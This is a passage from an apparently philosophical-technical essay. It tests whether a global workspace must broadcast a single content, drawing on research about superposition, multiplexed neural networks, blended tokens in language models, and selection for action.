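The averages in the table also do not show unlucky combinations. In a channel of 2,500 units, a typical overlap between two random directions is 0.02. If 25 contents each overlap with the same absent content by that amount and with the same sign, they give it a reading of 0.5, which is enough to reach the threshold. Guarding against such cases takes more units. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, reports that a single linear readout, which only multiplies and adds, needs a width that grows nearly with the square of the number of active features if it has to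 work for every combination. Twice as many contents would then need about four times as many units.

A more elaborate receiver can manage with fewer units by searching for a small set of contents that would add up to the whole broadcast, instead of checking each content separately. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, give two conditions under which compressed sensing guarantees that this search succeeds: only a few of the possible features are active, and the code roughly preserves the distances between different sparse combinations. Random codes usually meet the second condition if the number of units is at least some constant times k ln(n/k), where k is the number of active features and n the number of possible ones. For 25 active features out of 50,000, k ln(n/k) is about 190. When Liu and colleagues trained pairs of encoders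 and decoders on sparse features, recovery remained nearly perfect until the number of units fell below the threshold.

But the search takes extra computation, and every receiver that used several contents would have to do it or share the result. The Blums' reason for selecting centrally then applies again, because one competition can save each of millions of processors from running its own. So a designer can choose between a wide channel with simple receivers, a narrower one with complex receivers, and a very narrow one that carries a single content.

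Frady and colleagues calculate that networks that store information in superposition can hold about half a bit per neuron. An ordered list of 25 items from a vocabulary of 50,000 contains about 390 bits, so it would need about 800 neurons. They also trained a network to find a better code than the random ones, but it did not find one. Mixing contents therefore requires a certain number of neurons, but 800 is not many for a brain or a modern language model.

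### Many features in store, many contents at once

Researchers on artificial networks use the word "superposition" both for a network's ability to represent more features than it has units and for having many contents active at the same time. The two are easily confused, but the number of features a network can represent does not determine how many are active at once. Premise 2 concerns contents that are active together, so a large repertoire is not evidence against it.

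The experiments that made the idea popular show the difference. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks to pass five features through two units and then reconstruct them. When the features were often present, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it represented four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it represented all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

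When each feature is absent 90 per cent of the time, two or more of the five occur together only about 8 per cent of the time. The networks could store more features because they seldom had to share the channel. This is good evidence that a repertoire can exceed the number of units, but for channels this small it also comes close to supporting premise 2.

Shi and colleagues give a sharper example of the same problem. Three features have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, and the receiver treats negative readings as zero. If only one feature is active, the receiver recovers it exactly. If two are active at equal strength, it identifies both but reads each at half strength. If all three are equally active, they cancel completely, so no receiver could distinguish the broadcast from silence.

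The current definition of superposition allows failures of this kind if they are rare. Shi and colleagues require that feature directions overlap and that one decoder recover each feature to within a stated error, averaged over typical inputs. Two features can share a single unit and still meet this definition if one raises the unit's level by 1 and the other lowers it by 1. If each feature is present 1 per cent of the time, a suitable decoder accounts for about 99 per cent of the variance in each. But it fails whenever both are present, because they cancel out.

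Measurements can also mix up the two senses. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many "effective features" a layer represents and divides by its number of neurons. The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the layer's activity as a sum of a few directions from a long list. It adds up how much each direction is used over many inputs and calculates how evenly the use is spread. In toy models, where the right answer is known, the estimate correlated with it at 0.94. But because the estimate totals use over many inputs, a layer with exactly one of 1,000 features active at a time, each active equally often, would score 1,000 effective features.

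To find out how many contents a system holds at once, we have to count those active at a single moment. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. The largest had about 34 million features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge and one for brain science, though 65 per cent of them were never active in a sample of ten million tokens (words or pieces of words). On average, fewer than 300 features were active for each token. When the researchers changed a feature's strength, the model's output changed to fit the feature's apparent meaning, so later parts of the model respond to at least some of what is in the mixture.

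A few hundred features at once is far more than one, but it is an uncertain count of contents. It may be too low, because the training method penalised the autoencoders for using many features, and they accounted for as little as 65 per cent of the variation in the layer's activity. Several features may also be facets of one object, like the sides of the Necker cube, and so fail the independence test, which would make the count too high. The result still makes it hard to maintain that a shared channel carrying many things at once must be unreadable, because later layers depend on this one.

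### Clean neurons and a mixed stream

In late 2026 several researchers challenged the idea that artificial networks mix unrelated concepts in their neurons. Whether this rescues premise 2 depends on where the neurons sit. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the *residual stream*. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its results back to it. The neurons in this debate are units inside the MLPs, the blocks that do much of each layer's processing.

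Many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The most famous, in an image model, responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation became superposition, in which unrelated features share neurons because the network has too few. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence, including a circuit that Cammarata had helped discover. On this view, most apparent mixtures grow by association. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", even though that phrase does not contain "iy".

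Cammarata's preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B treat a neuron's positive and negative activity separately, as two "poles". Roughly 90 per cent of poles had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. Cammarata acknowledges that these numbers depend on what counts as one job. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of another Qwen model, also found that most neurons had one function or one dominant function, though some really were mixed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already shown that neurons give as sparse a description of a model as autoencoder features do.

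The result closest to our question comes from Anthropic. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron contributes to the model's output as well as what activates it. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or less of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in a Llama model adds "John" in two unrelated contexts, one about the author of the fourth Gospel and the other about a password-cracking program called John the Ripper.

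These findings concern the neurons, but a workspace is more like the stream, which all later layers can read. As Shone and Dunlap explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), each neuron multiplies one fixed vector by its level of activity and adds the result to the stream. Suppose a "bridge" neuron adds twice its vector and a "fog" neuron adds three times its own. The stream then holds the sum of both contributions, so its contents are mixed even though each neuron represents only one concept.

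We can't look for clean units in the stream itself, either. Elhage and colleagues point out that we could rotate all the directions in the stream, adjust the parts that read and write it to match, and get a model that behaves identically, so the stream's individual units have no special meaning. Rotation can also produce mixed neurons without superposition, a distinction that *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* draws in detail. If two features lie at right angles and each has its own neuron, rotating the features by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both. The features still do not overlap, so a receiver can read each one without crosstalk.

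Even perfectly clean neurons would leave a great many contributions to add up. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token to keep their prediction error from rising by more than 2.9 per cent. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. These neurons are spread over all the layers, and many may support the same concept, so this is not a count of contents.

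The neuron findings still suggest that a workspace might do well to broadcast a mixture and have each receiver separate out the part it needs before working on it. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects the residual stream, but not the neurons, to pack in extra features along nearly perpendicular directions, partly because packing them in everywhere would create too much noise. Shi and colleagues offer some theoretical support. They report that, for certain families of logical tasks, a network that can compute every task needs more width than a layer that only stores the answers.

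### Binding failures in vision-language models

We can test whether binding fails in practice by using models that handle images and text together. In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models Through the Lens of the Binding Problem* (2024), Campbell and colleagues gave leading models of the time pictures containing several simple objects. The models did well at finding an object with a unique colour. They did worse, especially in crowded pictures, when the target differed from the other objects only in its combination of features, such as a green L among red Ls and green Ts. They also made more errors in describing scenes where more of the objects shared features.

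If crosstalk were the only cause, errors would depend mainly on how many objects there were. The importance of shared features suggests the superposition catastrophe, since we would expect a system to swap two colours in its description if it had the right features but had lost the information about which object each belonged to. Campbell and colleagues compare these errors to those people make when they have to judge a picture too quickly to examine its objects one by one. If the comparison is right, attending to one object at a time is an effective remedy, which gives some support for a single winner in systems with poor binding.

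Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025), in *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, examined CLIP, a model that matches pictures to captions and supplies the visual part of many larger systems. CLIP condenses a whole picture into one vector of 768 numbers. They gave it a picture of a red square and a green circle with the caption "a green square", and used a heat map to estimate which regions affected the match. The heat map highlighted both objects, although neither fitted the caption. When the caption was "a green circle", it highlighted the right object.

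This is only one picture, so the researchers also looked for a general cause. They made 500 images, each containing one to five objects that varied across five shapes, six colours and five positions, and recorded the responses of 24,576 units in CLIP. Many of the most selective units responded to more than one feature. For example, one responded strongly to both circles and squares. For each pair of features, the researchers measured how much the 1,000 most selective units responded to both, and how often a simple classifier confused pictures containing one with pictures containing the other. Pairs that shared more units tended to be confused more often, but the correlation was weak.

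Even a strong correlation would not have shown that mixed units cause binding failures. The test measured only how often circles were confused with squares, which is a different error from giving the circle's colour to the square. A harmless rotation of the representation may also produce units that respond to several features.

A simpler explanation of CLIP's behaviour is that its training did little to encourage binding. CLIP is trained to match each picture with the right caption out of a large batch. If only one caption in the batch mentions a red square and a blue circle, the list of features is enough to find it, and recording which colour goes with which shape doesn't improve the model's score. Binding would be necessary if the batch also contained "a blue square and a red circle". CLIP's failures are therefore weak evidence that one vector cannot hold two bound objects, especially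 since Smolensky's method can hold them in four numbers.

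## Artificial networks that process several contents at once

A receiver has to compute something from a content as well as read it out of a sum, and in a deep network a mixture may pass through dozens of layers before anything separates it. Multiplying by fixed weights and adding cause no interference, because applying them to the whole sum gives the same result as applying them to each content separately and adding the results. But networks also need operations that lack this property, and these can make the contents interfere.

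A common type of unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose one content gives such a unit an input of 2 and another gives it −2. If the network processes them separately, the outputs are 2 and 0, which add up to 2. If it processes them together, the inputs cancel and the output is 0, so the first content has no effect on this unit. Losses like this would support Premise 2 well if they built up from layer to layer until no content was usable.

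### Forty sentences at once

*DataMUX* (Murahari, Jimenez and colleagues, 2022) trained transformers to process up to 40 unrelated sentences in a single pass. The aim was speed, and with 40 sentences the system ran about 18 times as fast as an ordinary transformer. Each sentence is assigned a numbered place, which has its own fixed random transformation. In one version, the transformation multiplies each of the 768 numbers that represent a token by its own random number. The system then averages the transformed first tokens of all the sentences, then the second tokens, and so on, to produce one sequence for the transformer to process.

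At the other end, a small network takes the mixed output and a vector that identifies one of the places. It recovers the representation of the sentence in that place, and a classifier then labels the sentence. The transformations therefore work as tags, much like Smolensky's roles.

The transformer learned to handle mixtures only after the researchers first trained it to recover the original tokens. It could then recover nearly all the tokens from mixtures of up to 20 sentences. When it had to judge whether sentences were positive or negative, mixing 40 of them lowered accuracy by only 2 per cent. For two harder tasks, finding names in a text and deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the paper's results section reports a drop of 10 to 15 per cent with 40 inputs, although its abstract puts the drop on the second task at under 4 per cent.

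The sentences also seemed to have little effect on one another. Murahari and colleagues mixed each of ten sentences with 30 different sets of companions and plotted the resulting representations. Representations of the same sentence stayed close together whatever its companions were. However, with 40 inputs, accuracy varied by about ten percentage points from one place to another.

The most useful result for premise 2 comes from a simpler experiment that mixed images of handwritten digits without the transformations. With N images in the mixture, accuracy fell to roughly 1/N, or about 12 per cent for eight images. We would expect about this accuracy from a network that recognised every digit but had to guess which place each one came from. When the researchers put random transformations back, a small network labelled about 78 per cent of the digits correctly in mixtures of eight, compared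 with about 95 per cent when it saw one image at a time. So much of the failure was a binding failure, which the transformations mostly repaired by acting as tags.

DataMUX resembles a broadcast in one important way, because many readouts take different contents from the same shared state. But a workspace also has to bring contents together, and DataMUX doesn't. It never has to determine whether the third sentence contradicts the ninth, for example, and its training rewards it for keeping them apart.

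### The trouble with attention

Transformers use an operation called attention to move information between tokens. For each token, the network scores how relevant the other tokens are and collects information from them in proportion to the scores. In DataMUX, all the sentences in a mixture share one set of scores. If one sentence needs information from its third word and another from its seventh, both get a mix of information from the two positions.

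Menet, Hersche and colleagues (2023) argue in *MIMONets* that DataMUX did well on language because its test tasks did not really need attention. They tried two tasks that do, in which a network has to find an earlier item in a sequence and report what went with it. An ordinary transformer scored 98 and 100 per cent on the two tasks. DataMUX scored 20 and 6 per cent with just two sequences in the mixture.

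Their own transformer scored 97 and 99 per cent with two sequences. It combines each sequence with a random key before adding them, and its attention calculation does not reduce each comparison to a single number while the sequences are still mixed. It also separates the sequences at the end of every layer and mixes them again in the next, so each mixture only has to last for one layer.

Even within a layer, more processing of the mixture lowered performance further. Menet and colleagues tested wide, single-layer versions on five tasks with long inputs. A comparable network that handled one input at a time averaged 60.9 per cent on these tasks. With two inputs, the average was 59.9 per cent when only attention worked on the mixture and 57.1 per cent when the whole layer did. With four inputs, the averages were 56.4 and 47.8 per cent.

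Images were easier, and for them Menet and colleagues used a 28-layer network that mixes the images after its first layer and separates them near the end. To limit interference, they trained the layers to preserve the angles between vectors, so that contents that started almost at right angles would stay that way. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small photographs in ten and a hundred categories, respectively.

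| Images in the mixture | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.5% | 83.2% |
| 2 | 96.9% | 82.3% |
| 4 | 95.6% | 78.4% |

These figures come from three separately trained networks. The researchers also trained a single network whose four places could hold either four different images or four copies of the same image. On CIFAR-100 it scored 78.2 per cent with four different images, 80.5 per cent with two, and 82.5 per cent with one. This is a rare direct measurement of what a channel gains from carrying one content. The gain was about four percentage points, but the network processed a quarter as many images at once.

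Later work has made mixing easier to add to existing systems. *RevMUX* (2024) uses reversible adapters to mix the inputs of a language model while keeping the model's own weights fixed. *Semantic Multiplexing* (2025) applies mixing to devices that send data over a few physical channels. An image network scored 93.1 per cent with eight tasks mixed, compared with 97.0 per cent with two. Enlarging the layer that processes the inputs separately improved accuracy, especially with many tasks.

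### Mixing words in a model trained on single words

All these networks were trained on mixtures or had extra parts that prepared the mixtures for them. An ordinary language model has no such training or parts. It writes one token at a time, and each token goes back in as an *embedding*, a vector that stands for that token. Its training includes no embeddings that are partly one token and partly another.

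In *Superposed Decoding*, Shen, Fan and colleagues (2024) gave such embeddings to Llama-2-7B without retraining it. They wanted to generate three drafts of a sentence, as an autocomplete feature might offer, with the computation needed for one. At each step they took the latest token of every draft, added up the embeddings with more weight on the more probable drafts, and fed in the sum. The model produced one list of likely next tokens for all the drafts together. The list didn't show which token suited which draft, so they matched them using simple statistical models based on how often sequences of two to six tokens occur in ordinary text.

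A larger model then scored the drafts on perplexity, a measure of how predictable text is, where lower is better. The three drafts averaged 5.0, 8.0 and 10.1, compared with 5.2 for a standard sampling method that wrote one draft at a time and 3.8 for always choosing the likeliest token. The strongest draft therefore scored about as well as standard sampling, while the other two were noticeably worse.

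The drafts also hardly conflicted. In one example about the *Titanic*, they differed only in whether the ship "struck" or "hit" the iceberg and whether the next word was "and" or "on". Nearly any continuation of one would fit the others. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the drafts often differ in wording but not much in meaning.

To explain why the method works, they compared the model's output for a blended token with the weighted sum of its outputs for the separate tokens. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The average similarity was at least 0.6 for the first ten tokens and declined after that. For longer texts, they suggest periodically picking one draft and restarting from it, which amounts to choosing a single winner each time.

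A similarity of 0.6 is weaker evidence than it may seem. Suppose two drafts have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and their separate outputs would be equally long and at right angles. A model that ignored the weaker draft would produce only the first output. That output's similarity to the correct mixture would still be 0.6/√(0.6² + 0.4²), or about 0.83. We need to test for the weaker content separately.

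Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*. They studied "soft thinking", in which a model feeds itself a probability-weighted sum of the embeddings of all the likely next tokens at each step, instead of settling on one token. Some researchers had hoped this would let a model follow several lines of reasoning at once.

Wu and colleagues recorded nearly a million steps while the model QwQ-32B solved competition mathematics problems. For each step, they compared the model's prediction after the blended token with its predictions after the strongest token alone and after the second strongest alone. The prediction after the blend was usually almost the same as the one after the strongest token, and often completely different from the one after the second strongest. This is unsurprising if the strongest token already had nearly all the weight.

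They therefore found points where the two leading tokens led to different lines of reasoning and set the weights to 0.6 and 0.4 by hand. They then used the logit lens, which treats a middle layer as if it were the last and lists the tokens it would make most likely. Both lines of reasoning grew stronger during the first two or three layers, after which the stronger one took over and the weaker one declined.

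Soft thinking also lowered the average scores of three models on eight benchmarks by about 2 to 6 percentage points, compared with ordinary sampling. Wu and colleagues recovered the loss, and gained slightly more, by adding random noise to the token weights. The models could still have been following one line at a time, led by whichever token had the largest weight after the noise was added, so the recovery does not show that they had begun to follow several at once.

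This is the best evidence in the section for a single winner, but it does not support premise 2 as stated. According to premise 2, a mixture garbles every content. Here the stronger content came through almost as clearly as it would have alone, and the weaker one disappeared. The later layers turned a blended input into a single content, although no designer had added a mechanism to do this.

### Several tasks from one prompt

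Language models can also blend tasks. In *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) gave models prompts with worked examples of several tasks in random order, followed by a question that did not specify which task to do. One prompt contained addition problems with answers in digits, English, French or Spanish, with 20 examples of each. When the question was 91 + 83, Llama-3 70B assigned the four correct answers probabilities of about 0.52, 0.13, 0.11 and 0.22.

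To assign a high probability to the correct answer for each task, the model had to work out all the answers, even if its output reflected only uncertainty about which task to do. The four forms of addition could share most of that work, but other combinations share less. In one, the tasks were to name a country's capital, name its continent or write the country's name in uppercase. Success varied, and when the tasks were to give the first or last letter of a word in upper or lower case, all three models tested gave almost no probability to the correct last letter.

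The mixture appeared even without training on mixed prompts. Xiong and colleagues trained a small model on prompts that each contained examples of a single task, such as copying the second of eight characters or copying the sixth. When they gave it a prompt with equal numbers of examples of both tasks, it assigned each task's answer a probability of about one half.

Xiong and colleagues also looked for the mixture inside the models. Earlier researchers had found that a model builds a "task vector", an internal state that encodes which task the examples demonstrate. With mixed prompts, the task vector lay between those for the separate tasks. When Xiong and colleagues inserted a weighted average of two task vectors into Llama-3 8B, the model gave substantial probability to the answers for both tasks. It also gave more probability to irrelevant answers than it did with a mixed prompt, so averaging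 is probably only part of what happens with mixed prompts.

Once the model writes its first token, it tends to continue with only one task. Xiong and colleagues call this "generation collapse". If the question is "France" and the model has written "Paris", for example, the continent task no longer fits the text. The model drops that task because its own output has become strong evidence for the other one, not because it has run out of room for two. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the weaker content faded inside the network before the model had chosen anything.

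### A search that needs only a set

Other researchers have trained models to reason with blends. In a "chain of continuous thought", the model's final internal vector at each step becomes its next input without first being converted into a token. Zhu, Hao and colleagues studied this method in *Reasoning by Superposition* (2025), using a network of points joined by one-way links. The model receives a list of the links, a starting point and two possible destinations, and has to decide which destination can be reached from the starting point.

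Suppose A leads to B and C, B leads to D, and C leads to E. A model has to work out whether E or F can be reached from A. If it reasons in words, it has to try B or C first. If it picks B, it reaches D, finds nothing more and has to go back. A continuous thought can contain both B and C, and the next one can contain both D and E. The model then only has to check whether E or F is present.

Zhu and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can solve the problem in this way, using as many steps as there are links in the longest route it might need. If the network has 100 points and that route has ten links, the transformer needs ten steps. In the best known result for a transformer of fixed depth that writes out its reasoning, the number of steps grows with the square of the number of points, so it would be on the order of 10,000 here. There may be faster written methods that nobody has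 found.

They also trained such a model on only the best route for each problem. Nothing in the training required it to represent other routes, but its vectors came to hold several possible routes at once. With two layers, it did better than a 12-layer model that wrote out its steps.

The only tag this mixture needs is a separate direction for each point. The model has to represent whether E is in the set, but not whether E was reached through B or C. A plain sum would not be enough if the question were which route to take. The proof also makes the directions exactly perpendicular, which prevents crosstalk but requires at least as many dimensions as vocabulary tokens. And the points are not mutually exclusive, since "we can reach D" and "we can reach E" are both true.

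*Emergence of Superposition* (2025) offers an explanation of why training does not push such a model towards a single route. It proves that, under mild assumptions, a score reflecting how strongly the model searches among nearby points stays bounded during training. This matters because attention converts scores into weights exponentially. An option whose score is 1 higher than another's gets about 2.7 times the weight, and one whose score is 10 higher gets about 22,000 times the weight. A model whose scores kept growing could therefore end up with one winning option, even though it only computed a weighted sum.

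Wu and colleagues suggest that language models follow one line of reasoning because of the transformer design and their training to predict the next token. The design alone is unlikely to be responsible, since Zhu and colleagues also used transformers in their work on continuous thought. But their model was tiny and had only one kind of problem to solve. Wu and colleagues note that it has been hard to train larger models to reason as well with continuous thought as with ordinary written reasoning, partly because the extra training can make a model lose knowledge.

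### Networks built around a workspace

None of these networks was designed as a workspace, but some others were. *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace* (2021) describes one in which specialised modules compete to write to a shared store of limited capacity. The competition can be soft, with every module contributing in proportion to its score, or hard, with only the highest-scoring modules contributing.

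The choice between soft and hard competition is similar to the choice between a blend and a winner, but not identical. Hard competition can let in several modules together, so an advantage for it would support selecting modules but not limiting the selection to one. Soft competition can be almost as selective as hard competition if one module scores far above the rest. And if the modules hold different parts of one scene, adding their contributions may assemble a single content rather than mix several.

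A similar problem arises with workspaces that combine the senses. *Semi-supervised Multimodal Representation Learning through a Global Workspace* (2023) belongs to a line of work that uses a common code for different kinds of input, such as pictures and text. Such a workspace can combine inputs by a weighted sum. If a picture of a red square has the code (1.0, 0.2) and the words "red square" have the code (0.8, 0.4), their average is (0.9, 0.3), which is close to both. Blending is harmless here because the inputs agree, and it may reduce noise. To test conflicting inputs, we would have to pair the picture with the words "blue circle" and see what the receivers do.

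A successor, *Zero-shot cross-modal transfer of Reinforcement Learning policies through a Global Workspace* (2024), concerns a different benefit of a common code. An agent can learn to act using one kind of input and then act on another without further training. This is a good reason to have a workspace, but it does not require two contents to be present at once.

### When a blend survives

Tags have the clearest support among the possible conditions for a blend to survive. In the experiment with handwritten digits, the networks trained on mixtures with and without tags, and the tags accounted for most of the difference. Receivers need tags only when it matters which content is which, so the route-finding model did not need them.

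The evidence that training explains the difference is strong but less clear-cut. Wu and colleagues' models were not trained on mixtures and lost the weaker content, while Zhu and colleagues' model was trained on them and kept several contents. But the two studies also differ in model size and type of problem, and only Wu and colleagues chose contents that led in different directions. A better experiment would train one model on blended tokens and measure how far through the layers the weaker token persists before and after training.

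Xiong and colleagues' results show that training on mixtures is not always necessary. Ordinary text never contains a word that is 60 per cent one thing and 40 per cent another, but a model trained on it has to predict what comes next when several kinds of answer are possible. This practice may be why it learns to prepare several.

A blend of several contents only has to last until the output, where the system makes its selection. A model that writes one token has to select one token, and the route-finder has to select one destination. DataMUX makes 40 selections at once because it has 40 outputs. The number of selections a system makes therefore depends on its number of separate outputs, and the selections can come after the shared processing.

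Premise 2 is false as a general claim about networks, since trained networks with tags can compute with several contents and give accurate answers for each. A limit of one content does not seem to be special either, at least for the image networks, whose accuracy declined gradually from one image to two to four. But DataMUX's results fell from nearly perfect to 20 and 6 per cent with only two sequences. When an operation has to use a single set of scores for everything in the mixture, even one extra content can be too many, and the network has to separate the contents first or choose between them.

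## Why many receivers may need the same choice

According to premise 3, receivers that take up different contents work against each other. This could happen even if every receiver recovered every content perfectly, so the networks that compute accurately with mixtures don't refute the premise. Their outputs never had to fit together. For example, DataMUX can label one sentence positive and another negative without any conflict, whereas a person walking past a tree has to go round one side or the other.

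### Steering between two good plans

Suppose an obstacle lies straight ahead of a walker. One plan steers 30 degrees left and another 30 degrees right. Either would work, but their average leads into the obstacle. An unequal mixture may also fail. If the obstacle is 2 metres wide and 5 metres away, any heading within about 11 degrees of its centre leads to a collision, and weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give a heading only 6 degrees off centre. The walker gets past only if one plan has at least 69 per cent of the weight, or more when the walker's own width is included.

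If the two numbers were estimates of the obstacle's distance, such as 4 and 6 metres, their average would probably be more accurate than either. Averaging fails for the steering plans because the good headings lie in two separate ranges with bad ones in between.

Human eye movements sometimes show this kind of averaging. When two targets appear close together and a person looks towards them as fast as possible, the eyes often land in the gap. If the movement starts slightly later, they are more likely to land on one of the targets. Landing in the gap does little harm because another eye movement can follow a fraction of a second later, whereas walking into a tree is harder to correct.

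A process that controls one movement, such as steering, often has to choose between rival plans. But it could make that choice itself while both plans are still in the broadcast.

### When each receiver chooses for itself

The choice becomes harder when several receivers have to act together, as when a person crossing a stream needs their eyes, arms and legs to work towards the same stepping stone. Suppose the broadcast carries content A with strength 0.6 and content B with strength 0.4, and each receiver independently picks A with probability 0.6. Two receivers would agree 52 per cent of the time, either because both pick A (0.36) or because both pick B (0.16). Five receivers would all agree only about 9 per cent of the time. Even if each picked A with probability 0.9, all five would agree only 59 per cent of the time.

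However, premise 3 has a serious problem, because receivers can make the same choice even when the broadcast contains more than one content. If they all read the same strengths and follow the rule "take the stronger content", they all take A, although the broadcast still contains B. Even if they chose at random, they would agree if they shared the random number, for example by all taking A whenever the number was below 0.6.

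A shared rule works perfectly only if the receivers get exactly the same message. Suppose instead that noise on each receiver's line adds its own error to the difference between the two strengths, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Agreement then depends on how close the contest is:

| Strengths of A and B | One receiver picks A | Two receivers agree | Five receivers agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.40 | 98% | 96% | 89% |
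| 0.55 and 0.45 | 84% | 73% | 42% |
| 0.51 and 0.49 | 58% | 51% | 8% |

When two options are nearly tied, receivers that follow the same rule agree hardly more often than if each tossed a coin. A default such as "if in doubt, take A" doesn't remove the problem, because noise will sometimes lead some receivers to apply the default and others not to. Noise that enters before the broadcast disrupts coordination less, because every receiver gets the same error, so they can still make the same choice, even if it is wrong.

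A competition before the broadcast would help with near ties. If it turned strengths of 0.51 and 0.49 into 1 and 0, the gap would be ten times the standard deviation of the noise, and the receivers would almost always agree. Stretching the strengths to 0.8 and 0.2 would also be enough, since the gap would be six standard deviations. The receivers only need a wide gap, so the broadcast can still include the weaker content for any process that can use it.

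Receivers may also disagree because they have different stakes. Suppose the strengths are probabilities, and the broadcast gives "dog" 0.6 and "wolf" 0.4. The process that names the animal should pick "dog". Suppose also that staying near a wolf is 20 times as bad as the effort of running away. The process that controls the legs should then make the person run whenever the probability of a wolf exceeds 5 per cent. These choices need not clash, since a person can run away while saying "it's probably a dog". A single winner would rule out any clash, but if the winner was "dog", the person would stay despite a 40 per cent chance of a wolf.

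Delays cause a different kind of disagreement. If A's strength falls steadily from 0.6 to 0.4 over 200 milliseconds while B's rises from 0.4 to 0.6, a receiver that reads the broadcast after 50 milliseconds takes A and one that reads it after 150 milliseconds takes B, though neither has made an error. Holding one winner for longer than the slowest receiver's delay would prevent this, which is a good reason for stability. A time stamp, like the one in each chunk of the Conscious Turing Machine, could also work if all the receivers acted on the message with the same stamp.

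### Selection for action

In 1987, Alan Allport and Odmar Neumann argued that attention is selective because an agent has to act coherently. This view, known as *selection for action*, differs from the common explanation that the brain lacks the capacity to process everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts selection for action among the theories that can explain selectivity without any limit on capacity. If this view is right, increasing a workspace's capacity would not remove the need to choose.

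The philosopher Wayne Wu, in *Attention as Selection for Action*, develops the idea with what he calls the Many-Many Problem. Someone facing a football and a basketball could kick either ball with either leg, but can do only one of these four kicks at a time. Even if the brain could process everything needed for all four, the person would still have to select one, or no kick would happen.

According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, Dehaene and colleagues made a similar argument about the workspace in 2021. They wrote that an organism "must act and therefore cut through the multiple possibilities" to settle on a single course of action. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini agree that an agent needs a coherent picture of the world, and that its plans would suffer if this picture kept changing dramatically. But they doubt that coherent action requires the nonlinear ignition that the neuronal theory describes.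 The calculations above partly support this doubt, because any process that opened a wide enough gap between the contents would let the receivers agree.

Wu's account also counts against a strictly uniform choice, because receivers that have to choose the same object may need different information about it. When someone reaches for a glass, the intention may be no more specific than "reach for that glass", but the hand needs the exact width of the glass where the fingers will close. The hand has no use for the colour, which a process that describes the glass may need instead of the width.

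The need to act coherently also doesn't directly explain binocular rivalry, the standard example of contents that exclude each other. A viewer who only watches two pictures alternate has no action to choose. Wu agrees with a suggestion that the process resolving the rivalry may be selection without attention, because the person plays no part in it. Something other than the current action must be preventing the viewer from seeing both pictures at once, although the mechanism may have evolved because it usually helps with action.

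### Tasks that share parts of a network

Selection for action explains why a person can't kick two balls at once with one leg. It is less obvious why people struggle to do two things at once that use different parts of the body. Feng, Schwemmer and colleagues (2014), in *Multitasking versus multiplexing*, point out that the prefrontal cortex, which is important for controlling tasks, has about three billion neurons, so a shortage of neurons seems unlikely to be the reason.

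People can learn fairly easily to repeat speech aloud while copy-typing a text. Reading a text aloud while typing from dictation is much harder, although it uses the same ears, eyes, mouth and hands. In the easy pair of tasks, information goes from ear to mouth and from eye to hand along separate routes. In the hard pair, both tasks need the brain's representations of word sounds and spellings, but for different words.

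Musslick and Cohen (2021), in *Rationalizing constraints on the capacity for cognitive control*, give a small example of how such clashes arise. A network sees the word "green" in red ink and has learned three tasks:

- *naming* the ink, which connects colour to speech;
- *reading* the word, which connects word to speech;
- *pointing* according to the word, which connects word to hand.

Naming a colour and reading a word aloud both use speech, which can't produce "red" and "green" at once. Reading a word and pointing in response to it share an input. Naming and pointing share neither an input nor an output, but doing them together can still cause an error. The network has to activate its word units for the hand and its speech units for the colour. The connections for reading already link these two groups, so the word reaches speech as well. If naming sends "red" to speech at a strength of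 1 and reading sends "green" at 1.5, the network says "green" when its task was to name the colour.

In *A Mechanistic Account of Constraints on Control-Dependent Processing* (2019), Musslick and Cohen tested how much this depends on the strength of the unwanted connection. They trained networks on two tasks with separate inputs and outputs, and varied how much they also trained them on two crossing tasks, which linked each original task's input to the other's output. The more training the crossing tasks received, the worse the networks performed the original pair together. Training the crossing tasks 30 per cent as much as the originals was enough to impair performance. A pair of tasks with no crossing connections was almost unaffected. Sharing part of a network is therefore harmful only if it introduces enough conflicting information.

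*Universal limits to parallel processing capability of network architectures* (Petri, Musslick and colleagues, 2017) turned this into a general rule. Two tasks clash if they share an input or an output, or if a third task connects the input of one to the output of the other. By this rule, every pair of tasks in the ink example clashes, so the network can do only one at a time. If it had never learned to read aloud, it could do two at once.

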